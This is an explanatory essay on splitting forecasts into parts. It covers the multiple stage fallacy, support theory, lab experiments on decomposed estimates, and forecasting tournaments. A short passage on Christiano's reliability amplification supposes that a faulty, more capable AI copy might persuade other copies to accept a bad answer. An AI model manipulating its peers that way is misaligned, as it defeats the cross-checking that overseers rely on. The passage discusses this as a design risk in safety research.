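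In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that in practice the errors tend to go in one direction, and that long chains can make almost anything look improbable. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. According to Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, they ran from an early "free-for-all" through the first state votes to an "endgame" at the party convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, put it at 74%.

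Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged Trump's chances in the later stages by how they looked in August. The chain rule instead requires the probability that Trump would pass the fifth stage given that he had already passed the first four. By then, anyone would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a weak one has a 40% chance. His chance of passing the first stage is 50%, and each stage he passes makes it more likely that he is strong.

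| Stage | Chance of passing, given that he passed all the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 6 | 87% |

Multiplying these gives 11%, seven times the 1.6% from using 50% for every stage. A candidate who has passed four stages has a 72% chance of passing the last two, close to the markets' figure for Trump. The initial 11% is still low, and Yudkowsky accepts that a low early probability for Trump may have been reasonable.

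Forecasters also tend to leave out other routes to the outcome. As Arbital points out, Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that he had no convention fight to win in the sixth. And people are reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. To match the markets in March, a forecaster would have needed to give about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which Yudkowsky thinks would have sounded overconfident. If someone never gives a step more than 80%, adding steps will drive her answer towards zero, which gives a sceptic a motive to add them.

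Silver's forecast is weak evidence that chains usually mislead people. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and Yudkowsky chose this example after Trump had done surprisingly well. Silver later said his big mistake was that the early forecasts hadn't come from a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*.

### Can forecasters fix the problem?

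Yudkowsky recommends avoiding the method altogether. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman replies that people can misuse it but that it is probably good in general. Kaufman had a personal interest in the question, because Yudkowsky had also criticized his estimate of his own chance of being revived through cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death.

Kaufman points out that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business was the chance of this happening in a society that hadn't collapsed. He had also considered physical revival instead of a computer simulation of his brain, but gave it less than 0.1%. He admits that his first version included too many "other" reasons for failure, which together came to 75%, and says he fixed this in a later one. He also denies having been a motivated sceptic,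 saying he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability had to be for him to sign up.

But he agrees that it is very hard to imagine that several surprising things have already happened and to adjust the estimates for later steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrates this with Kaufman's figures for cryonics, which implied about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, one explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would make nine of the ten remaining reasons for failure less likely. Kaufman would have to think through such explanations for about 30 steps.

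Asking conditional questions therefore makes a correct answer possible, but it doesn't ensure that people revise their estimates far enough. Records of past cases can help, as they do in Kaufman's example of a successful chain, the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate what share of website visitors will buy something. He believes that estimating each step works much better than guessing the overall rate, though he gives no figures. A business can measure what share of the people who fill a basket go on to pay, so it doesn't have to imagine a situation to get a conditional probability. Nobody has comparable records for unusual presidential candidates or for reviving frozen bodies.

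Missing routes are easier to add. In the tram example, an 80% chance of finishing the line in time and a 50% chance of enough passengers gave 40%. Suppose that if the city misses the deadline, it still has a 30% chance of reaching the target by opening part of the line. This route adds 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percentage points, so the total is 46%. The routes must not overlap, or the forecaster will count some possibilities twice.

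Splitting might also improve forecasts by making people think more carefully, even if it biases the numbers. niplav expected long chains to push a language model's forecasts too close to zero, but changed position after a small test in which GPT-4 did better with them. niplav's best guess is that the bias is real but the benefit of clearer thinking outweighs it.

### How listing possibilities changes their probability

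Kaufman mentions that Yudkowsky regarded even the later version of his estimate as an "unpacking" trick. The term comes from support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler introduced in *Support Theory* (1994) to explain how people judge probabilities. According to the theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give two descriptions of the same event different probabilities.

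Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the mathematics. Each description A has an amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the possibilities that a description includes, called unpacking, tends to increase its support. "Joe will fly to Miami for business or for pleasure" gets more support than "Joe will fly to Miami", although few people would fly there for any other reason. Judging the two reasons separately and adding their support tends to give an even higher total.

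Suppose someone's support is 6 for the tram line reaching its target and 4 for missing it, so she puts the chance of missing it at 40%. The organiser then mentions strikes, cheap petrol and construction delays. If this raises her support for missing the target to 6, her probability of missing it rises to 50%, even though all three were already ways to miss it.

The effect of splitting a question depends on what the forecaster lists. Each step in a chain could go wrong, so a longer chain draws attention to failure and makes success seem less likely. Listing alternative routes to success makes it seem more likely. A forecaster who adds routes to correct an estimate that a chain made too low could therefore end up with one that is too high.

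Doctors' judgements show the same effect. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two more conditions. The doctors with the short list gave an average of 50% to "none of the above", while those with the long list gave an average total of 69% to the three added conditions and "none of the above". The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

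The longer list may well have improved these judgements by reminding doctors of conditions they had overlooked. But a second experiment produced probabilities that couldn't all be right. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart-attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them about one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dying in hospital | 14% |
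| Leaving hospital but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living between one and ten years | 55% |
| Living more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

Since exactly one of these outcomes must happen, the probabilities should add up to 100%. All four averages were also higher than the frequencies in the medical literature. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave the same case to medical students and asked half about survival in hospital and half about death, the averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So the doctors weren't simply exaggerating whatever outcome they had to judge. The excess appeared when the alternative to the named outcome combined several unnamed ones.

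An organiser can reduce this problem by asking each person about every possibility and requiring the answers to add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues also suggest comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. For the tram line, that would mean listing ways to succeed as well as ways to fail. Dividing separate judgements by their total is less reliable, because it assumes that people inflated them all in the same proportion. Brenner and Koehler argue that when one possibility looks strong, people examine the alternatives less carefully. They describe an earlier experiment about a murder with five suspects, where the probabilities of guilt had a higher total when the evidence against each suspect was stronger.

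Support theory has exceptions. It implies that the probabilities of two opposite outcomes add up to 100%, as they did for the students. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports totals both above and below what simple addition requires. An organiser therefore can't correct for unpacking by subtracting a fixed amount.

### Mistakes in trees of subquestions

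A forecaster can keep splitting the parts until she has a tree of small questions. Each may be easy, but a large tree has many places to make a mistake. Suppose the final answer is right only if all 100 answers in the tree are right. If each is right 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, the final answer is right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

One remedy is to ask three people every question and use the majority's answer. With two possible answers, the majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. If each person has an error rate e, this happens with probability

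3e² − 2e³

Taking the majority of three independent answers to each question cuts an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. A tree of 100 questions then gives the right final answer 97% of the time, for three times as much work. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann used the same principle to show how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. The parts that count the votes can fail too, so his design works only if every part fails rarely enough.

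Voting helps much less if people make the same mistakes, as with the jurors who all relied on one witness. Suppose each person is still wrong 1% of the time, but all three make some of these mistakes together.

| Part of each person's error rate that all three share | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| A tenth | 88% |
| Half | 60% |
| All | 37% |

An average reliability of 99% can also include a few very difficult questions. Suppose people always get 98 of the questions right and have a 50% chance on each of the other two. The final answer is right 25% of the time, and voting doesn't improve this, because a majority of three people who are each guessing is still right only half the time. An organiser who could identify the two difficult questions would do better to spend her extra effort on them.

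Other trees limit the effect of a mistake. If the forecaster splits a question into separate scenarios and weights each by its probability, a scenario with a 5% weight can't change the final answer by more than 5 percentage points, however badly she misjudges what would happen in it. Mistakes matter most in chains of reasoning where each answer depends on the previous one.

Amplification schemes for AI systems face this problem too, because they combine the work of many copies of an assistant. If ten copies each go wrong 1% of the time, and any one of them can spoil the result, the group goes wrong almost 10% of the time. Paul Christiano has proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, in which three copies discuss a question, each propose an answer, and vote on which proposals to approve. Two copies can outvote a third that has gone wrong, but they have to recognise which answers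 are good. If they can't, and choose one of the three proposals at random, the group is no more reliable than a single copy.

Open questions make this harder than counting votes in a machine, because they may have many good answers. In one of Christiano's examples, 99 of the 100 possible answers are good, and each copy picks one at random. The copies will rarely agree, so unless they can judge each other's answers, they can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A faulty copy that was much more capable than the others might also persuade them to accept a bad answer. Numerical forecasts are easier to protect, because a single wild forecast has little influence on the median. If three people say 5%, 60% and 70%, the median is 60%.

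Discussing and voting also leave each copy with less time to work on the question. Christiano therefore expects them to make the system more reliable but less capable, and expects splitting to do the reverse. He hopes alternating between the two can improve both reliability and capability, which he considers plausible but uncertain. Yudkowsky objects more generally to Christiano's approach in comments published by MIRI, an AI safety research institute. He thinks Christiano's answers to some of the difficulties would make others worse, and he doesn't see any concrete setup in which the whole scheme works.

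## Laboratory experiments on split and direct estimates

In experiments on splitting, researchers usually ask some people to estimate a quantity directly and others to estimate its components. They then combine the second group's estimates arithmetically and compare both sets of answers with the true value. Most experiments use questions whose answers are in an almanac, so they test how well people estimate unfamiliar facts and only indirectly how well they forecast.

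### Guessing large numbers

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon ran an early test with 151 business students at the Wharton School. They had found little earlier evidence apart from a 1972 study in which splitting improved predictions of how long patients with Hodgkin's disease would live.

One of their questions was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half of the students answered directly. The others estimated six numbers: the U.S. population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used, and the percentage of packs that were colour. Dividing the population by the family size and multiplying by the other four numbers gives an estimate of the total. The true total was 51 million. The people who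 chose the parts didn't know the true answers, so they couldn't steer the students towards them.

Armstrong and colleagues measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. If the truth is 10, guesses of 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5, and a perfect guess has a ratio of 1. The researchers tested three groups of students with slightly different instructions. The table gives the median error ratio for direct answers, then for split answers.

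| Question (true answer) | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. families (57 million) | not asked | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year (2.7 million) | 5.3, 2.2 | 5.4, 2.3 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film (51 million) | 21.1, 2.1 | 10.2, 7.0 | 5.1, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced (1.8 billion) | 103.2, 2.1 | 18.0, 7.4 | 9.0, 5.7 |
| Postcards in a contest (66.5 million) | not asked | 831.3, 147.8 | 351.0, 184.7 |

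Splitting did worse in only one of the 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It made almost no difference to estimates of the number of families, which students could already estimate well, but it prevented many of the worst errors on other questions. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers.

But splitting an estimate can't supply knowledge that people lack. In one contest, a Philadelphia radio station promised a rock concert to the high school that sent in the most postcards with the handwritten message "Carefree Sugarless Gum". If 300,000 pupils had taken part, each would have had to write about 220 cards to reach the actual total. Students who estimated the total by splitting it into the number of participants and the cards per participant were still typically wrong by a factor of more than 100.

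The students who answered these questions in parts also had the advantage of being given the parts. In a small additional test with two questions, 11 students who had to come up with their own parts did worse on both than 11 who were given them, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

### When the answer is large and uncertain

People have little feeling for very large numbers. The original article on the postcard contest misprinted the total as 66.5 billion, and other researchers repeated the figure without questioning it. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, cite this error to support their hypothesis that splitting helps mainly when the answer is both extreme and uncertain. Someone who has no idea how many billions of bushels of wheat the world grows may still be able to estimate smaller, more familiar quantities and calculate the answer from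 them.

MacGregor and Armstrong first reanalysed older experiments, including one that MacGregor and two colleagues had published in 1988. Six of its questions had answers with more than seven digits, and people disagreed widely on them. When MacGregor and Armstrong averaged each group's estimates on a logarithmic scale, the average of the direct estimates was typically wrong by a factor of 99 and the average of the split estimates by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and more agreement, such as the number of physicians, the direct average was wrong by a factor of 1.8 and the split average by a factor of 2.3.

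They then recruited 280 people through a newspaper at the University of Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates for ten new questions. This table gives the average error ratios, again calculated on a logarithmic scale:

| Question | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|
| **Large answers** | | |
| Area of the U.S. in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
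| Car accidents in a year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| **Small answers** | | |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of U.S. presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the U.S. in a year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |

Splitting improved five of the six estimates of large numbers and worsened three of the four estimates of small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but this figure comes from subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only the gains for the area of the U.S., car accidents and wheat were statistically significant.

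Because only six questions had large answers, the typical gain also depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose. After looking at the older studies, they changed their definition of a large answer from more than seven digits to seven or more. This added the question about the area of the U.S., which showed one of the biggest improvements. Without it, the median improvement is a little under twofold.

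The result for Argentine immigrants shows how splitting can make an estimate worse. The answer was only 2,800, but the split version required an estimate of the U.S. population, and the median estimate of that was off by a factor of about two. The people estimating the parts also disagreed about each one as much as other people disagreed about the whole, so the split estimate was likely to be worse.

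The size of the answer therefore seems less important than whether people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong say the split failed on *TV Guide* because it didn't produce more accurate estimates of the parts. Size also depends partly on the unit, since a distance has more digits in inches than in miles.

They suggest a practical test for important questions. An organiser who suspects that people are very uncertain should first get direct estimates from about 20 of them. If the higher estimates run to seven digits or more, she should compare how much people disagree about the whole, the parts and the recombined answer. If they disagree least about the whole, she should use the direct estimate. The test can't detect an error that everyone shares, but it would have led an organiser not to split the immigration question.

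Splitting may not produce many precise answers, even where it prevents huge mistakes. Across all ten questions, 9.0% of split estimates fell within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of direct ones. People were overconfident with both methods. Those who split expected about 33% of their answers to be that close, and those who answered directly expected about 39%.

### Estimating a range

A planner may need a plausible range for a number as well as a best guess. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, tested whether splitting improves such ranges. They asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each of several almanac quantities, including a value that the truth should exceed only 1% of the time. Some participants judged the quantity directly, some used a split the researchers had prepared, and others devised their own.

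Neither kind of splitting significantly improved the accuracy of people's median estimates or the calibration of their ranges, but splitting did reverse the direction of their errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and the true value was often above the number people thought it had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Split estimates tended to be too high, and the true value was often below the bottom of the range.

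This result is more troubling than the failure on Argentine immigrants because the researchers took care with the parts. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion and colleagues gave participants the correct U.S. population, and participants said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. An organiser therefore can't rely on people's feeling that a split makes a question easier as a sign that it makes their estimates more accurate.

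MacGregor and Armstrong support their hypothesis by citing another 1993 experiment on probability distributions, by Hora, Dodd and Hora. Splitting gave more accurate estimates for three quantities with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's annual sales in Hawaii. This suggests that splitting can still help when people are asked for a whole distribution, though three quantities are too few to settle the matter.

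When direct answers tend to be too low and split answers too high, averaging the two might be more accurate than either. In a 1991 experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, people who had estimated a quantity by two methods generally settled on a figure between the two results. MacGregor and Armstrong don't say whether this figure was more accurate.

### Adding up sales forecasts

A company can forecast its total sales by forecasting sales of each product and adding the results. Errors usually affect the result less when estimates are added than when they are multiplied, but Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas found in *The Sum and Its Parts* that adding product forecasts can still be much worse than forecasting the total directly.

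Their participants, mostly students, saw 80 periods of past sales and then forecast the next period 30 times in a row. Some saw and forecast only the total for two products. Others forecast each product separately. In a third version, one person forecast the first product and another the second, and the researchers added the two forecasts. The table shows the average error in the forecast of the total and the error of the best possible statistical forecast.

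| How the two products' sales moved | Best possible | Direct | Split, one person | Split, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70.9 | 88.7 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Together | 97.9 | 124.4 | 120.4 | 111.7 |
| In opposite directions | 17.6 | 19.2 | 45.4 | 59.1 |
| Lasting changes together, temporary ones opposite | 60.2 | 70.6 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Lasting changes opposite, temporary ones together | 70.9 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 95.9 |

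Splitting helped modestly when sales moved independently or together, although one person's improvement wasn't statistically significant when sales moved together. When sales moved in opposite directions, splitting more than doubled the error. Kremer and colleagues attribute this to people's forecasts varying more when the data they see look more erratic. If customers keep switching between two products, the sales of each jump up and down while the total hardly changes, so someone who sees the total has little reason to make erratic forecasts.

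Participants also failed to use one product's sales as evidence about the other's. Suppose customers gradually move from one product to the other, while good weather temporarily raises the sales of both. If both suddenly sell well, the increase is probably temporary. In the last row of the table, the best forecast of total sales therefore moved only 15% of the way towards each new total. The direct forecasters moved 42% of the way, while those who forecast the products separately moved between 63% and 71%, even though they could see both products' sales.

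Experienced forecasters had the same problem. The researchers gave a version of the same task to 23 professional forecasters from a large American company, along with a statistical forecast. In the situation from the last row, the forecasters' average error was 94.6 when they forecast the products separately and 83.8 when they forecast the total.

For the tram line, an organiser should therefore consider how passengers move between the three branches. Forecasting the total directly may be better if a new stop on one branch mostly attracts people from another, but adding up separate forecasts is more promising if a growing city brings passengers to all three.

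### Trends, seasons and special events

Forecasters can also split the pattern in past figures. In a 1990 experiment by Edmundson, people made more accurate forecasts when they judged the trend and the seasonal pattern separately than when they extended the whole series by eye. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) also found that when several special events had disturbed a series at once, people did better if they estimated the effect of each event rather than the combined effect.

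In *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models*, Petropoulos, Kourentzes and colleagues (2018) extended this idea to choosing a statistical model. They randomly assigned 693 people, including 90 practitioners, to one of two versions of a task with 32 monthly series. One group picked a forecasting model from a list of four. People in the other group ticked one box if they saw a trend in the series and another if they saw a seasonal pattern. Each combination of ticks corresponded to one of the same four models, which the computer then used to make the forecast.

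| Way of choosing | Average percentage error | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Person picks a model | 23.5% | 1.03 |
| Person ticks trend and season | 23.3% | 0.98 |
| Standard statistical rule picks a model | 24.6% | 0.97 |
| Five people tick boxes, and their forecasts are averaged | 21.7% | 0.90 |

The scaled error is the average error of the forecasts divided by the average error, on the past data, of repeating the previous month's figure. Ticking boxes reduced the scaled error by about 5% but hardly changed the average percentage error. The people who ticked boxes also received extra graphs of the trend and seasonal pattern, with instructions for reading them, so the graphs may account for some of the improvement. Averaging five people's forecasts reduced the scaled error by a further 8%.

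A 2015 review by Armstrong, Green and Graefe is much more favourable to splitting. According to Tessier and Armstrong's *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (2015), the review found 16 studies that compared errors, and splitting improved accuracy in all of them. Eight studies measured the improvement, which averaged 35%. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Henrion and colleagues, or with the 1994 finding that splitting made small estimates less accurate.

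Tessier and Armstrong's own example also shows how splitting can be credited with an improvement that came from averaging. They forecast sales by American hotels and motels by estimating the current level and adding the expected change. Splitting the forecast helped them see that the estimate of the current level needed improvement, so they averaged a government survey with a statistical model instead of using the survey alone. This reduced the average error from 15.4% to 11.0% with one model of the change, and from 11.2% to 6.2% with another. The forecasts they compared it with were split in the same way, so the improvement came from the averaging.

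### Building causal networks

A forecaster can divide a question into causes and effects by drawing a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which every effect has a probability for each combination of its causes. In an example from *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Desai and colleagues, 2020), a journey has a 40% chance of traffic and an 80% chance of rain. Traffic alone causes a delay 90% of the time, and rain alone causes one 60% of the time.

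If the two causes work independently, the chance of a delay is 67%. Avoiding the traffic would reduce it to 48%. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. A traveller who knows only that she is late should raise her probability of traffic from 40% to 57%. If she then learns that it rained, she should lower it to 52%, because the rain partly explains the delay. People often get this last step wrong, but software can calculate it automatically.

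Researchers in Australia and Britain developed BARD, a program that helps beginners draw these networks. Its intended users were American intelligence analysts. Cruz and colleagues gave three difficult reasoning problems to 59 people working alone. Those with BARD averaged 48% of the marks for questions about probabilities, compared with 20% for people who had a blank document and general training in probability. When the markers also gave credit for explanations, the averages were 48% and 32%.

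The full system adds discussion by the Delphi method, in which people see each other's anonymous contributions and can revise their own. In an earlier experiment, even a small amount of this discussion had improved the networks people drew. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) describes a test of the whole system with 256 participants, who worked on three problems over five weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of 25 teams of six to nine people, which used BARD, or to a group of 58 people who worked alone with Google's ordinary office software. The teams' average advantage was very large, ranging from 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores.

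But the individuals had no teammates and didn't get BARD's training or report templates, so the experiment can't show how much the networks contributed. The comparison makes sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to test the complete system against the way analysts usually work. To isolate the benefit of networks, they would have needed teams of the same size that discussed the problems without drawing networks.

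The problems also stated the necessary probabilities, so each had an undisputed answer. BARD can help people draw the right conclusions from such figures. But a forecaster estimating how likely a city is to finish its tram line has to supply the probabilities herself, and neither experiment tested whether BARD would make those more accurate.

### Does splitting just make people think longer?

A commenter on niplav's *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argues that even the favourable results are in doubt because splitting a question involves extra thinking. The 1994 experiment is particularly open to this objection. Because time was short, MacGregor and Armstrong gave people who split questions only half as many per session, so these people may have had about twice as long for each one.

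The 1975 experiment included a better comparison. Armstrong and colleagues told everyone in their third group to use the full 15 minutes, whether they answered directly or in parts. The second group had been told only that the task would take less than 15 minutes. Direct estimates of film, tobacco and postcards were about twice as accurate in the third group as in the second, as one would expect if extra time helps. Dividing the direct error by the split error shows how the advantage of splitting changed:

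| Question | Advantage in group 2 | Advantage in group 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Dropouts | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Film | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Tobacco | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Postcards | 5.6 | 1.9 |

The advantage shrank on three questions, including the two hardest, but remained on most of them. Effort may therefore explain a substantial part of the gain, but not all of it. This is only a rough estimate, because the researchers also reworded the questions, reversed their order and removed a cash prize, and they couldn't be sure that people spent the whole 15 minutes thinking about the questions.

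Later designs controlled for some kinds of effort. Cruz and colleagues allowed both groups two and a half hours for each problem, but the BARD users had three and a half hours of training and the other group had one and a half. In the two-person version of the sales experiment, each participant made 30 forecasts, the same number as someone forecasting the total directly. Splitting still helped when sales moved independently or together. But each split forecast combined two people's work, so a stricter test would have compared it with the average of two direct forecasts.

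Longer thinking can't easily explain why splitting made the estimates of Argentine immigrants almost ten times worse. The choice of parts matters too. Another commenter on niplav's post suggests that badly chosen subquestions could take up time that people would otherwise spend on questions of their own. If splitting only encouraged people to think longer, it could still be useful, but asking them to spend another ten minutes on the original question might be a simpler way to do that.

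### The shortage of tests on yes-or-no forecasts

The 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which niplav quotes, found surprisingly little work on splitting from the previous 25 years. Only a few studies had compared split forecasts with direct forecasts by a control group. Many proposals instead relied on what the reviewers called an "act of faith" that smaller judgements must be better, or on the fact that splitting leaves a record of the forecaster's reasoning.

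niplav points out that even the favourable experiments tell us little about multiplying probabilities. Separating the trend in monthly sales from the seasons is very different from estimating the chance that a candidate will win six successive contests. One commenter replied that forecasters already use such chains in sport, for example when they calculate a football team's chance of winning the World Cup from its chances in each match. But they have thousands of earlier matches to learn from, which a forecaster rarely has for a political or technological event.

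Two older experiments did test probabilities, with different results. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people to forecast real events, including compound events. The researchers also calculated probabilities for the compound events from people's judgements of the parts, including conditional probabilities. The calculated probabilities showed no better calibration or discrimination than people's direct forecasts, although a sample of 36 people could easily miss a small benefit.

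The more favourable experiment is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. They split each probability according to a related event, as in the example of the city's charge on drivers. The results were more accurate than direct probabilities, apparently because they contained less random error and were less extreme. Multiplying probabilities in a chain doesn't reduce these problems in the same way, so this result is consistent with the one from Wright and colleagues. The experiment doesn't show that the related event gave students any new insight, because averaging several direct answers from each student might have worked as well.

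niplav proposes a small experiment that would test chains directly. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using a chain for a random selection of questions and some other method for the rest. They could make 70 forecasts in less than six hours. Fixing the time would deal with much of the objection about effort, but 70 forecasts are probably too few. If individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two sets of 35 would have a standard error of about 0.06. Since always answering 50% earns a score of only 0.25, the experiment would detect nothing smaller than a very large improvement. Having different people answer the same questions by both methods would make the comparison more precise, because some questions are much harder than others.

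## Forecasting tournaments and the gain from pooling

Few experiments on splitting have used yes-or-no forecasts of real events, but there is a lot of such evidence on pooling. Most of it comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events around the world. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023) reports totals of over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts.

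The winning group was the Good Judgment Project, which psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania helped to lead. Its members wrote most of the analyses of the results. They had some interest in their methods looking good, but they made their data public.

### How the tournament worked

One question, which opened in September 2011, was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of the year. It did not. Other questions concerned the Syrian civil war, bond yields, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. IARPA chose this mixture to limit the advantage of specialised knowledge.

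Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) describe the project's design in *Crowd prediction systems*. Each of the four seasons lasted about nine months and had between 85 and 147 questions with a known outcome. Half of the questions stayed open for more than 82 days. All the forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree, their average age was 36, and over 80% were men. Anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season received a $150 gift certificate, later raised to $250, regardless of accuracy.

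People could change their probabilities as often as they liked. The project gave each person's latest forecast a Brier score for every day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. Someone who skipped a question received the average score of the active forecasters in her group, so she gained nothing by choosing only questions that everyone found easy.

The project randomly assigned some people to a probability tutorial that taught them to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. It also randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons, but each made their own forecast. After each season, the project invited the most accurate 2% of forecasters to work together in elite teams as "superforecasters". In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*,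 Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report that the training, the teams and the selection of top performers all improved accuracy.

### Individuals, averages and markets

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) compares individuals' forecasts 30 days before each question's outcome. The scores in this table use the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

| Forecasters | Typical individual's score | Questions |
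|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.21 | 191 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.19 | 191 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.14 | 191 |
| Superforecasters, in elite teams | 0.08 | 140 |

On the superforecasters' 140 questions, trained people in ordinary teams also scored 0.14, so easier questions don't explain the superforecasters' advantage. The untrained individuals did surprisingly badly. The researchers worded every question so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo, and estimated that change happened about 19% of the time. Forecasting 19% on every question would have earned a score of about 0.15, better than the typical untrained forecaster's, though nobody knew the 19% rate in advance. Some of the forecasts being scored were weeks old, because the researchers assumed that anyone who hadn't changed a forecast still believed it.

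In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts of untrained people who worked alone improved on a typical individual's score by about a quarter, lowering it by about 0.05 to roughly 0.15. Always giving the base rate would earn the same score.

Atanasov and colleagues measured the gain from more elaborate methods. In the fourth season, they compared crowds of ordinary forecasters with smaller crowds of superforecasters on 136 questions. They scored the forecasts on the 0-to-2 Brier scale over the whole time each question was open.

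| Method | Ordinary crowd | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of team members' forecasts | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Weighted and extremized average of team members' forecasts | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Weighting and extremizing improved on the simple average by 11% in the ordinary crowd and 6% among the superforecasters. Replacing the ordinary crowd with superforecasters improved the simple average by 27%, so the choice of people mattered more than the choice of formula.

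For ordinary teams, the weighted method used only the most recent 20% of forecasts. It gave the person with the best record about 16 times as much weight as someone in the middle, and gave more weight to people who updated often. It then extremized the result with a = 1.5 in the formula from the theory of averaging. The test was fair because the researchers chose these values from earlier seasons, as an organiser would have to.

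### Why the market results changed

In the project's markets, people used play money to trade contracts that paid $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't. A price of $30 therefore represented a probability of 30%. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes a test with more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons, in which the market was more accurate than the simple average of people's stated forecasts. But team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate people, and recalibrated the result. The team forecasts had their biggest advantage early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

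That market relied on finding a buyer for every seller, which is difficult when few people are interested in a question. The fourth-season market instead let people trade with a computer that always quoted a price:

price of "yes" = $100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and b determines how easily the price moves. The project set b to 250, so buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market would move the price from $50 to $59.87. In the third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned over 1,300 people to either a computerised market or a conventional one. The computerised market scored 0.211 and the conventional one 0.245, and the differences were larger on questions that attracted few traders.

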